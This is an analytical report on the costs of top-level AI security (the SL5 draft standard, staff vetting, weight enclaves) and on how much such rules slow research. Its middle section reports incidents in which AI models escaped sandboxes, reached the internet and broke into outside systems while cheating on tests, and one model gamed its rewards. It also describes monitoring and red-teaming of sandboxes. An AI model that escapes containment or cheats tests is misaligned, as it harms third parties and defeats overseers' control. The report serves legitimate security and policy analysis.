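The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make this possible for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI developers will be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. (The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives the time as three to six months.) The task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

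The draft deals mainly with work that a developer has to start years ahead, such as securing AI chips. An AI chip usually sits in a host computer, and an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the chip's memory. The draft calls for chips that can refuse the host access, reject unauthorised code, encrypt what they send one another and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to build these features into the chip's design, so a developer must ask for them before the design is finished. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection.

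The buildings also take time to construct. Every machine on the protected network, and every place where staff can access that network, must be inside a "Red Zone". This is an enclosure built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold sensitive material, with unbroken walls, radio shielding, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and normally no windows.

The third long job is building the capacity to vet staff. The draft sorts positions into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

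Once all this is in place, the developer can carry on as before until it decides to activate SL5. The draft doesn't describe the activation, but the developer would presumably spend the six months moving models, code and people into the prepared buildings and getting its research tools to work there. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for SL3, a much lower level, and allows six to 12 months to put them in place. Six months for SL5 is therefore believable only if almost everything is ready beforehand.

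### Strict rules around the weights, looser rules around research

The draft divides the protected network in two to limit the slowdown after activation. The whole network is behind an air gap. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and any system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the models and studying their inner workings all take place in the enclaves.

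Only digitally signed code that has passed testing may run in an enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a few lines, look at the result and try again. Hardware limits how much data can leave, even if an attacker gets past every other defence.

Researchers can prototype quickly outside the enclaves, though still behind the air gap. They may run code that hasn't had a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The draft intends this particularly for automated AI research, in which a protected model inside the enclave proposes an experiment that runs outside. To save bandwidth, the enclave could send out only a summary of results, or a high-level plan that a less capable model then carries out.

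How much this helps depends on how much research needs the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a company's work needs them and goes at half speed, while the rest goes at 95 per cent of normal speed. If the tasks are done one after another, work that used to take 12 months takes about 15, so the overall speed is about 80 per cent of normal. If all the work went at half speed, it would take 24 months.

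Under this division, the ban on interactive coding applies to safety researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need the weights, but not to many of the people running experiments on smaller models. The draft therefore reduces the total slowdown but does little to address the worry that strict security delays safety research most.

Its rules on staff are also more burdensome than its rules on code. Only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every access point to the wider network is in a Red Zone, an ordinary researcher would apparently need either the vetting meant for custodians of the weights or a constant escort. If later versions keep this rule, it could cancel out much of the savings from the small enclaves.

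### The costs the draft leaves open

The largest unsettled cost concerns training spread over several sites. Companies may train this way because one site can't supply enough power or chips, but the sites have to keep exchanging large updates. Under the draft, each enclave must stay within one facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Anything above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, or force developers to do it very differently. They speculate that developers could synchronise the sites once a day by carrying the updates between them.

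A courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day moves an average of 23 megabytes a second, which isn't necessarily slow. But a training method that needs updates every few seconds can't use a daily delivery. The group is asking for evidence on whether long-distance links could be secured against attacks by states. If they could, a looser rule might be possible.

Incoming data adds another burden. Someone could hide instructions or poisoned examples in material that a model will read, so the draft keeps all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers. The draft also doesn't set a figure for the bandwidth limit or estimate the total cost or the effect on research speed. This design alone can't show whether SL5 would be affordable or ruinous, because it leaves some of its most important settings unspecified.

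The answer also depends on whether the developer wants to run trained models or develop new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would run trained models for national security and emergency work, and concludes that they could be built today with proven technologies. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach, but running a trained model is a much narrower task than developing a new one.

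### Which government practices would not transfer

In *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk given ten months before the draft, task force co-lead Lisa Thiergart argued that developers should not adopt wholesale the methods governments use to keep secrets from other states. The draft offers alternatives to most of the practices she objected to.

| Government practice | Thiergart's objection | What the draft offers |
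|---|---|---|
| Extreme compartmentalisation | Prohibitive loss of productivity | Isolates the weights and lets people experiment more freely in the wider network |
| Official security clearances | Too slow for the industry | Vetting by the company, in five levels |
| Staff of US citizens only | Many technical staff are not citizens and may be impossible to replace | Leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equal standard |
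| Moving engineers to remote data centres | Engineers don't want to live in the desert | Encrypted links to protected offices elsewhere, for example in San Francisco |

These choices show how much the cost of a single security level can vary. The SL5 benchmark by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes living quarters on site, while the task force's version lets a researcher keep working in San Francisco, though in a windowless room without a phone.

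Thiergart described her staffing figures as informal and based on her own dealings with the companies. She thought, for example, that perhaps 70 per cent of technical staff at xAI, which develops the Grok models, were East Asian. Even if she is right, it is unclear how many of them are US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a firmer estimate, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. But that group includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Based on the two figures, a citizenship rule would probably be very damaging, but neither shows how many people it would exclude.

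In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. If Anthropic had been able to screen users by nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, though its foreign employees would still have lost access.

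Just Security proposes instead matching the vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities would be asked about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. This is much like the draft's five levels, and it too is limited because private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

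### Sharing the cost of better tools

Some security measures are costly today because nobody has yet built convenient versions of them. Brundage doubts that companies can afford extreme security on their own. He proposes that governments, philanthropists and companies develop the missing tools together and publish what they learn. He compares this with single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many services and made work both safer and easier.

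Brundage gives priority to two projects. One is confidential computing, which uses hardware features to protect data while a computer is processing it. He says the existing versions can't yet handle the largest models, and nobody has tested them enough against serious attackers. He suggests research grants, tax credits for chip companies, and a promise from governments to consider these features when they award contracts. The other project is a set of open-source designs for internal interfaces that would let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to take it. A small company could adapt these designs for its own chips instead of starting from nothing.

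Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, found some support for this programme among more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance among possible areas of work, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. A shared library of guidance and tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit from some of the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked for this bias, but the rankings are still opinions about what would help.

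Developers could save a lot by sharing tools. If five developers each spend $100 million building the same tool, the total is $500 million. If they split the $100 million cost of building it once and each spend $10 million adapting it, the total is $150 million, or $30 million each. Better tools may also save time, for instance by letting researchers fine-tune a protected model without asking for special access. But some delays would remain, such as waiting for a second person to approve an action when a rule requires it. Brundage himself expects some irreducible costs.

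### When rivals adopt the same rules

Shared tools reduce the burden of security on each company, while shared rules change how the remaining burden affects its position relative to rivals. If a developer works at speed *s*₁ for *T* months and its rival works at *s*₂, the developer's lead changes by (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × *T*, measured in months of normal progress. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical developer from the start of the report, which has a two-month lead and works for a year at 75 per cent of normal speed.

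| Rival's speed | Developer's lead after a year | Developer's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | −1 month | 3 months |
| 90 per cent | 0.2 months | 3 months |
| 75 per cent | 2 months | 3 months |

When both companies slow down equally, the developer keeps its lead and the relative cost disappears. The absolute delay remains in every row, and customers still bear it. Some people would welcome the delay. In an open letter, AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harms.

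The same rules won't slow every company equally. A ban on networked training across sites hurts a company with five medium-sized data centres more than one with a single enormous one, and a strict vetting rule hurts companies with more staff who are hard to vet. Researchers would also have less reason to leave over the rules if every employer had them, including foreign competitors. If American companies all accept a 25 per cent slowdown for a year and Chinese companies don't, the Americans keep their places relative to one another but lose three months relative to China, not counting the benefit of whatever the rules prevent China from stealing.

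Governments could bring about joint adoption by requiring it or paying for it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the U.S. government to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Thiergart suggested that companies reaching a given security level could get cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Such a reward could help even a company whose rivals refuse to follow, if the extra power lets it train sooner and make up part of the delay.

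### Objections to relying on a switch

Preparation costs money even if nobody ever uses it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues in a proposal for a national SL5 programme that having the option to adopt SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for government research on secure hardware, but less so when a company's best engineers spend months redesigning its systems. The institute estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

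Whether this is worth paying depends on how likely the defences are to be needed. Suppose preparation costs $1 billion, and an unprepared developer would lose $10 billion by stopping work to build the defences in a hurry. Preparation then pays for itself if the chance of needing them is above 10 per cent. The programme can also proceed in stages. The Institute for Progress would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train large ones. The sites could serve government customers in normal times and house a model found after training to be dangerous. This would partly meet Fist and colleagues' condition that such policies should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk never arises.

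A switch that nobody has tried may also fail. A company that has never done research in an enclave can't know which of its tools will break there, or how many of its staff will fail the vetting. According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't match. These exercises would test the defences. To measure the effect on research speed, a company would need to have a team do its ordinary work under the full rules for a few weeks and compare the results. This would also supply some of the measurements that the debate lacks.

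Practice can't shorten the warning a developer gets. If it decides to activate SL5 only when a dangerous model is finished, the model may spend up to six months under weaker protection. The developer therefore has to decide about six months before it needs the protection, on weaker evidence. It also needs enough suitable hardware. If only a fifth of its chips are in buildings that meet the standard, it may be able to activate SL5 within six months but then have to train its most sensitive models on that fifth.

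Finally, if a security level is easy to switch off, a company may do so under commercial pressure. A company that sees a rival about to release a better model has a strong incentive to conclude that the threat has passed. The draft makes this easier because it lets the company's own security chief or site manager certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Joint preparation doesn't solve the problem, since each company would still prefer to switch the level on after its rivals and off before them.

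One remedy is to make the rules slower to lift than to impose. A company could bind itself to give two months' notice and obtain an outside review before relaxing them. If it works at 75 per cent of normal speed under the rules, two unnecessary months would add half a month to its lag.

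## How much strict security slows research

Every estimate of a lag depends on how fast a developer can work under strict rules, and so far those speeds have been guesses or illustrations. No frontier developer appears to have published a measurement. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's disclosure from the summer of 2026, when it tightened its security in a hurry and reported some of what it had stopped and for how long.

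### OpenAI stops work and restarts it piece by piece

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was trying to cheat on its test.

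OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July. In its first public statement, it warned that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported.

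On 7 August OpenAI said, as a second reason for slowing down, that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It therefore stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August many jobs and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still waiting. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that parts of Astra's development and release had been delayed by "several weeks" and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

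These dates give a rough range for the delay to the largest run. It was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. If OpenAI would otherwise have been running it from 20 July, the delay was 39 days.

OpenAI hasn't put a price on the "great cost". Outside experts guessed that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4 several years earlier. But these guesses leave out the experiments nobody ran and the time of the staff whom OpenAI moved to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended).

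OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs into the new environments first, which should have reduced the effect on safety research, but it hasn't reported how quickly those jobs returned to normal.

OpenAI was also losing time to weak security. On 4 July, before anyone understood what was happening, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages, and engineers had to rebuild it. So it would be a mistake to compare the summer's progress with that of a summer in which nothing went wrong.

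### The price of monitoring

The pauses ended, but the new monitoring uses compute for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. Automated systems check a model's actions, and any of its reasoning they can read, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the monitored inference compute (the compute used to run a model rather than adjust its weights), though the overhead varies a lot between jobs.

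Monitoring that adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for inference slows research by much less than 20 per cent. If a company can't get more chips, it can do 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2*f*) as much computing work as before, where *f* is the fraction of its computing power that originally went to the inference it now monitors. OpenAI hasn't published *f*. The company could still do 95 per cent as much work if *f* were a quarter, 91 per cent if it were a half, and 83 per cent if everything needed monitoring. Research also depends on people's ideas and on code, so it would probably slow by less than these figures. A company that can buy more chips can make up the lost computing power with money, but it can't easily do the same for time that staff spend waiting for permission.

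Alarms also cause delays. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outsiders can't estimate the lost time without knowing how often that happens. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing security standards, adds that AI clusters may handle too much data for ordinary monitoring to be feasible, and that the cost of idle computers complicates any decision to contain an attack. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day costs $4.8 million.

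### What Astra's release can and can't tell us

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capabilities index, gave the model 167, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI measured at the frontier from September 2024. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September.

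These indices are too coarse to show whether the slowdown did any harm. At 14 points a year, a complete stop of two weeks would set scores back by about half a point, and one of six weeks by about 1.6 points. The score of one older model, o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch AI's tables. Nobody knows what Astra would have scored, or when it would have come out, if OpenAI had carried on as usual. Some of the longest delays also fell on runs for future versions of Astra, so any damage from those would show up in later models.

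A larger problem with using this case is that OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, and only secondarily to prevent theft. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists restrictions on outgoing traffic and alarms for unusually large transfers, which would also hinder someone stealing weights, and the company tightened access to the weights themselves. But most of the new controls apply to code that models write and run. They don't include the rules that people expect to hurt research most at SL4 and SL5, which divide researchers into compartments, require months of vetting and stop researchers from discussing their results.

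So OpenAI's experience may understate how much strict protection against theft slows research. It could also overstate the delay from any measures that do carry over, because the company was rebuilding in an emergency and a planned upgrade would probably interrupt less work. The account of the delays also comes from OpenAI itself. The company has a reason to exaggerate them, because it wants regulators to see it as careful, and a reason to play them down, because it wants investors to see it as on schedule.

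### Another pause, then training offline

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release began, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

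During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. More repairs may follow. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

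In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new approach of training frontier models without the live internet. The models instead use what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most testing. If OpenAI is right, even a restriction that sounds severe may slow research only slightly once a developer has built a good substitute. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until its safeguards are good enough to justify wider access, but hasn't specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

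Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that air-gapping data centres, or disconnecting them altogether, would in effect mean housing research teams inside them, in Iowa for example. He doubted that the benefits would justify this for a company doing it alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, includes his objection and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who was tired of being told simply to unplug the models. The engineer explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, using many different tools and resources. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet, but this is still a long way from air-gapping, since researchers can apparently still reach the models.

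By mid-November the company was still training offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases but does not say by how much.

The two dated pauses add up to 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. If all research had stopped on those days and run normally on the others, OpenAI would have worked at 66 per cent of its usual speed over the period. If the pauses had stopped only half of its research, the figure would be 83 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened, because some jobs were on hold for longer than the pauses, while people whose training runs had stopped could write code, analyse old results or plan the next experiment. The pauses also resulted from the move to tighter security, so they are little guide to how fast OpenAI works now that it has moved.

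### Anthropic's pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It paused external tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on, for several weeks. The company wanted time to harden its sandboxes and install real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

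By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring software. These pauses came on top of a security effort it had begun in April, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers. That effort was partly a defence against well-resourced attackers, so it is more relevant to theft than anything OpenAI did in July.

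Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month to stop models from learning to cheat. The freeze had little to do with security, but it shows why the research time lost to a pause is hard to measure. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring rules that a model could trick. Training on faulty tasks wastes computing power and can teach a model bad habits. Finding the faults therefore improved later training and made up for some of the lost month, but we can't work out how much from the length of the freeze.

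Neither company has published a figure for how much research it lost to its security measures. Both disclose what they stopped or how many people they moved, but not what their researchers produced before and after. Anthropic does give an exact figure for one loss unrelated to security. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards.

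### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

People who argue about secret research often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, wanted each person to know only what the job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he defended the rule as good for both management and security. He wrote that it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity.

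Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, believed the rule had badly delayed the bomb. The delay he claimed is usually given as about 18 months. He complained that different people held different parts of what the project needed to know about uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that secrecy kept them from putting the parts together.

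Groves took command less than three years before the first test, so a delay of 18 months would have been more than half of that time. But neither Szilard's claim about the delay nor Groves's claim that his rule made the work more efficient could be tested, because there was no second project without compartments to compare it with. Each man also had a side to defend, since they had quarrelled for most of the war.

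The project didn't apply the rule evenly, either. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on letting scientists talk to one another, and they met regularly to discuss problems from across the laboratory. Mail was censored and travel was limited, but discussion inside the laboratory was fairly open. The SL5 Task Force has roughly this arrangement in mind for experiments outside its weight enclaves. The bomb's quick completion is thus weak evidence that compartments are harmless, because the scientists with the hardest design problems were less strictly compartmentalized.

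The physicist Richard Feynman came closer to measuring the slowdown in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). He described a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and who solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began working at night and inventing better methods. They then solved nine problems in three months, which was nine times as fast.

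Relaxing the rules at an AI developer is unlikely to bring a ninefold gain. Feynman had taken over the group at about the same time, the soldiers had learned from the first three problems, and one of the new methods was to run several problems through the machines at once. He also told the story 30 years later and may have exaggerated. The soldiers had known nothing about the purpose of their work, while an AI researcher in a compartment would still know that the work was meant to improve a model. Still, once the soldiers understood the problem, they found shortcuts that nobody had asked them to look for, and strict need-to-know rules make that less likely at an AI developer too.

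### Studies of researchers cut off from others

Published comparisons of similar teams inside and outside classified workplaces are hard to find. Studies of other barriers to information use much better methods than the wartime recollections, but they are less directly relevant to strict security.

The closest thing to a measure of the effect on research output comes from the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. After the war, a boycott of German and Austrian scientists kept many of them apart. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on the newest research from abroad with those who had relied mainly on research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison helps separate the effect of losing information from that of the general disruption. The scientists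 who had relied on foreign research went on to publish fewer papers in leading journals and produce less research that earned Nobel nominations.

Compartmentalisation causes a similar loss, since it also stops researchers from seeing other people's latest results. However, the separation described here was between countries and lasted for years. Two teams in the same company can have a manager who sees both teams' work and can pass on what matters.

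*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) examines the secrecy orders that the US government put on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, but also held back later inventions that built on the secret ones. Much of this loss fell on outsiders who would have learned from the patents. AI developers already keep many of their methods unpublished, so the extra loss from stricter rules would fall mostly inside the company. Gross's results don't show how large that loss would be.

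The setting most like an AI company is Microsoft in 2020, when nearly everybody began working from home because of the pandemic. Yang, Holtz, Jaffe and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 of its US employees. Some had already worked remotely before the pandemic, which let the researchers separate the effect of remote work from the other effects of that year. Company-wide remote work cut the share of collaboration time spent with colleagues in other groups by about a quarter, even though nobody had been forbidden to talk to them. A rule against such contact would presumably cut it further. But the study didn't measure how much good work was lost, and a company could hold far fewer meetings without its research suffering much.

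### What a useful measurement would look like

The figures from AI developers in the table are recent and relevant but unverified, and none measures research speed. The academic studies in the table compare groups properly but cover other kinds of work.

| Measure or event | Reported cost | Source | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks for that work | OpenAI | Company's own account; effect on overall progress unknown |
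| Hold on the largest training run | At least 10 days, perhaps 39 | OpenAI | Company's dates; the upper figure assumes a start on 20 July |
| Monitoring of models that use tools | About 20 per cent of the monitored inference compute | OpenAI | Company's estimate; varies between jobs |
| Second pause, in September | 11 days | The Tribune | Clear dates from the company; no measure of lost research |
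| Pause in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic | Company's own account; no measure of lost research |
| Compartments in the Manhattan Project | About 18 months | Szilard | A critic's judgement, which Groves disputed |
| Keeping the purpose of calculations from staff | Work nine times slower | Feynman | Recollection; several things changed at once |
| Loss of access to foreign research | Fewer leading papers | Iaria and colleagues | Good comparison; distant setting |
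| Wartime secrecy orders on patents | Fewer later inventions | Gross | Good comparison; mostly measures losses to outsiders |
| Company-wide remote work | A quarter less of collaboration time spent across groups | Yang and colleagues | Large and careful; measures contact, not output |

A developer could get much better evidence by running its own trial. If it planned to bring in SL4 rules for all its research teams within a year, it could draw lots to decide which teams start in January and which in July, then compare the two groups over the first six months. For each team, it would record how long experiments take from proposal to result and how many the team completes. Senior researchers who don't know which group a result came from would judge its value, since a team might finish more experiments by choosing easier ones. The company would also report results separately for the first month,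 because people are slow while they learn new tools, and for safety teams, to see whether the rules slow them more than other teams.

If output normally varies between teams by about 30 per cent (one standard deviation), the trial would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent slowdown, and about 141 to have the same chance of detecting a 10 per cent slowdown. Comparing each team with its own earlier record would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot. A large developer could therefore find out whether strict rules slow its research by a quarter, but it might struggle to tell a 10 per cent slowdown from none.

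Even a good trial would miss the loss from ideas that never cross from one compartment to another, because both groups would suffer if half the company stopped sharing its results. To measure some of that loss, the developer could give a few trusted people access to every compartment and have them record each time one team spends weeks on a problem that another has already solved.

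## Whether lost research time compounds in a race

Even if a developer knows exactly how much its security rules slow research, it cannot tell how long the delay will be a few years later. A month lost today may still be a month's delay in two years, or the delay may have shrunk to a few days or grown to most of a year. The outcome depends on how easily companies learn from one another and on what a company gains by being ahead.

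### Compounding alone does not lengthen the lag

The formula for the lag, (1 − *s*) × *T*, also holds when progress compounds, although it was introduced with the assumption that progress doesn't, so long as a developer's speed depends only on how far it has already come. A developer that works at 90 per cent of normal speed for a year makes 10.8 months' progress, so it is 1.2 months behind schedule when it drops the rules.

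This result doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving. Suppose each model helps build the next, so that progress keeps getting faster. The developer reaches the fast stretch 1.2 months late, moves through it as quickly as it otherwise would have, and finishes it still 1.2 months late.

The lag can shrink if some of the progress comes from outside the company. Chips improve whether or not a developer follows strict rules. If better chips later double everyone's speed, the work the developer missed takes 0.6 months instead of 1.2, so its lag falls to 0.6 months.

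The rules may also slow only part of what makes models better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers have multiplied the computing power they train on by four to five each year, on top of the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods. On those figures, methods account for about 42 per cent of progress (counted in logarithms, since the gains multiply). If strict rules slow only the work on methods, by 10 per cent for a year, the lag is half a month. This assumes that methods and computing power contribute separately, which may be wrong, because some methods help only at large scale. Security can also delay training runs directly, as OpenAI's pauses did.

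### A fixed lag can still mean a widening gap

Lag is measured in months, but customers and governments care about what the models can do. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lag of *L* months has 2^(−*L*/*D*) times the capability it would otherwise have had. The table gives examples.

| Time for capability to double | Level after a lag of 1.2 months (10 per cent slower for a year) | Level after a lag of 3 months (25 per cent slower for a year) |
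|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 81 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 2 months | 66 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 1 month | 44 per cent | 13 per cent |

In each column, the lag stays the same and only the speed of the field changes. A company could therefore be right that it is still just five weeks behind, even when its customers are right that its models have become much worse than they would have been.

How alarming this looks depends on the measure. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by a steady 14 points a year. At that rate, a lag of 1.2 months equals 1.4 points, and it will still equal 1.4 points next year if the rate holds.

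When progress keeps accelerating, a developer that stays a fixed time behind the leader has a shrinking fraction of the leader's capability. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with countries whose economies follow the same accelerating curve from different starting sizes. The largest country's share of world output keeps growing, even though each smaller country reaches any given size a fixed number of years later. The same curve can describe AI developers. It rises towards a point where capability would be infinite, which no real company could reach. A developer 1.2 months behind has 91 per cent of the leader's capability when the leader is a year from that point, but 50 per cent when the leader is 1.2 months from it.

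Forethought has also modelled how fast progress might become once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. It expects a jump in speed because developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 10 per cent that ten years would fit into four months. These estimates depend on assumed values for three main parameters. A lag of 1.2 months would equal 3.6 months of progress at the old pace in the first case and three years in the second.

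The gap can also narrow again by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts it helps less limit further progress. If capability doubles every month during a spurt and every four months afterwards, a developer with a lag of 1.2 months falls to 44 per cent of its expected level and later recovers to 81 per cent. The developer is still 1.2 months behind, but that delay makes less difference to capability once growth slows. The lasting harm then comes from whatever happened while the gap was wide.

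### How the lag can change after the rules have gone

So far the lag has stayed fixed because the developer's speed depended only on its own progress. In a race, its speed also depends on how far ahead of or behind its competitors it is.

A developer that trails its rivals can study what they release, hire from them and avoid their dead ends. Suppose each month of lag adds 10 per cent to its speed. A developer 1.2 months behind then works at 112 per cent of normal speed. The lag *L* follows d*L*/d*t* = −*kL*, with *k* = 0.1 a month, and halves in about seven months.

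But a developer that trails may also lose customers, and with them the money for chips and staff. Suppose that each month of lag reduces its speed by 10 per cent. Then d*L*/d*t* = *rL* with *r* = 0.1, and the lag doubles in about seven months. Both effects probably operate at once, so the lag changes at the rate (*r* − *k*)*L*. The table starts from a lag of 1.2 months on the day the rules end.

| Months since the rules ended | Learning from rivals is stronger (*r* − *k* = −0.1) | The effects cancel out or neither exists | Falling behind feeds on itself (*r* − *k* = 0.1) |
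|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 | 0.4 months | 1.2 months | 4 months |
| 24 | 0.1 months | 1.2 months | 13 months |

The values of 0.1 are illustrative, and nobody has measured either *r* or *k* for AI developers. In the table, the developer's loss from the same strict year, measured two years later, ranges from a few days to more than a year depending on these values.

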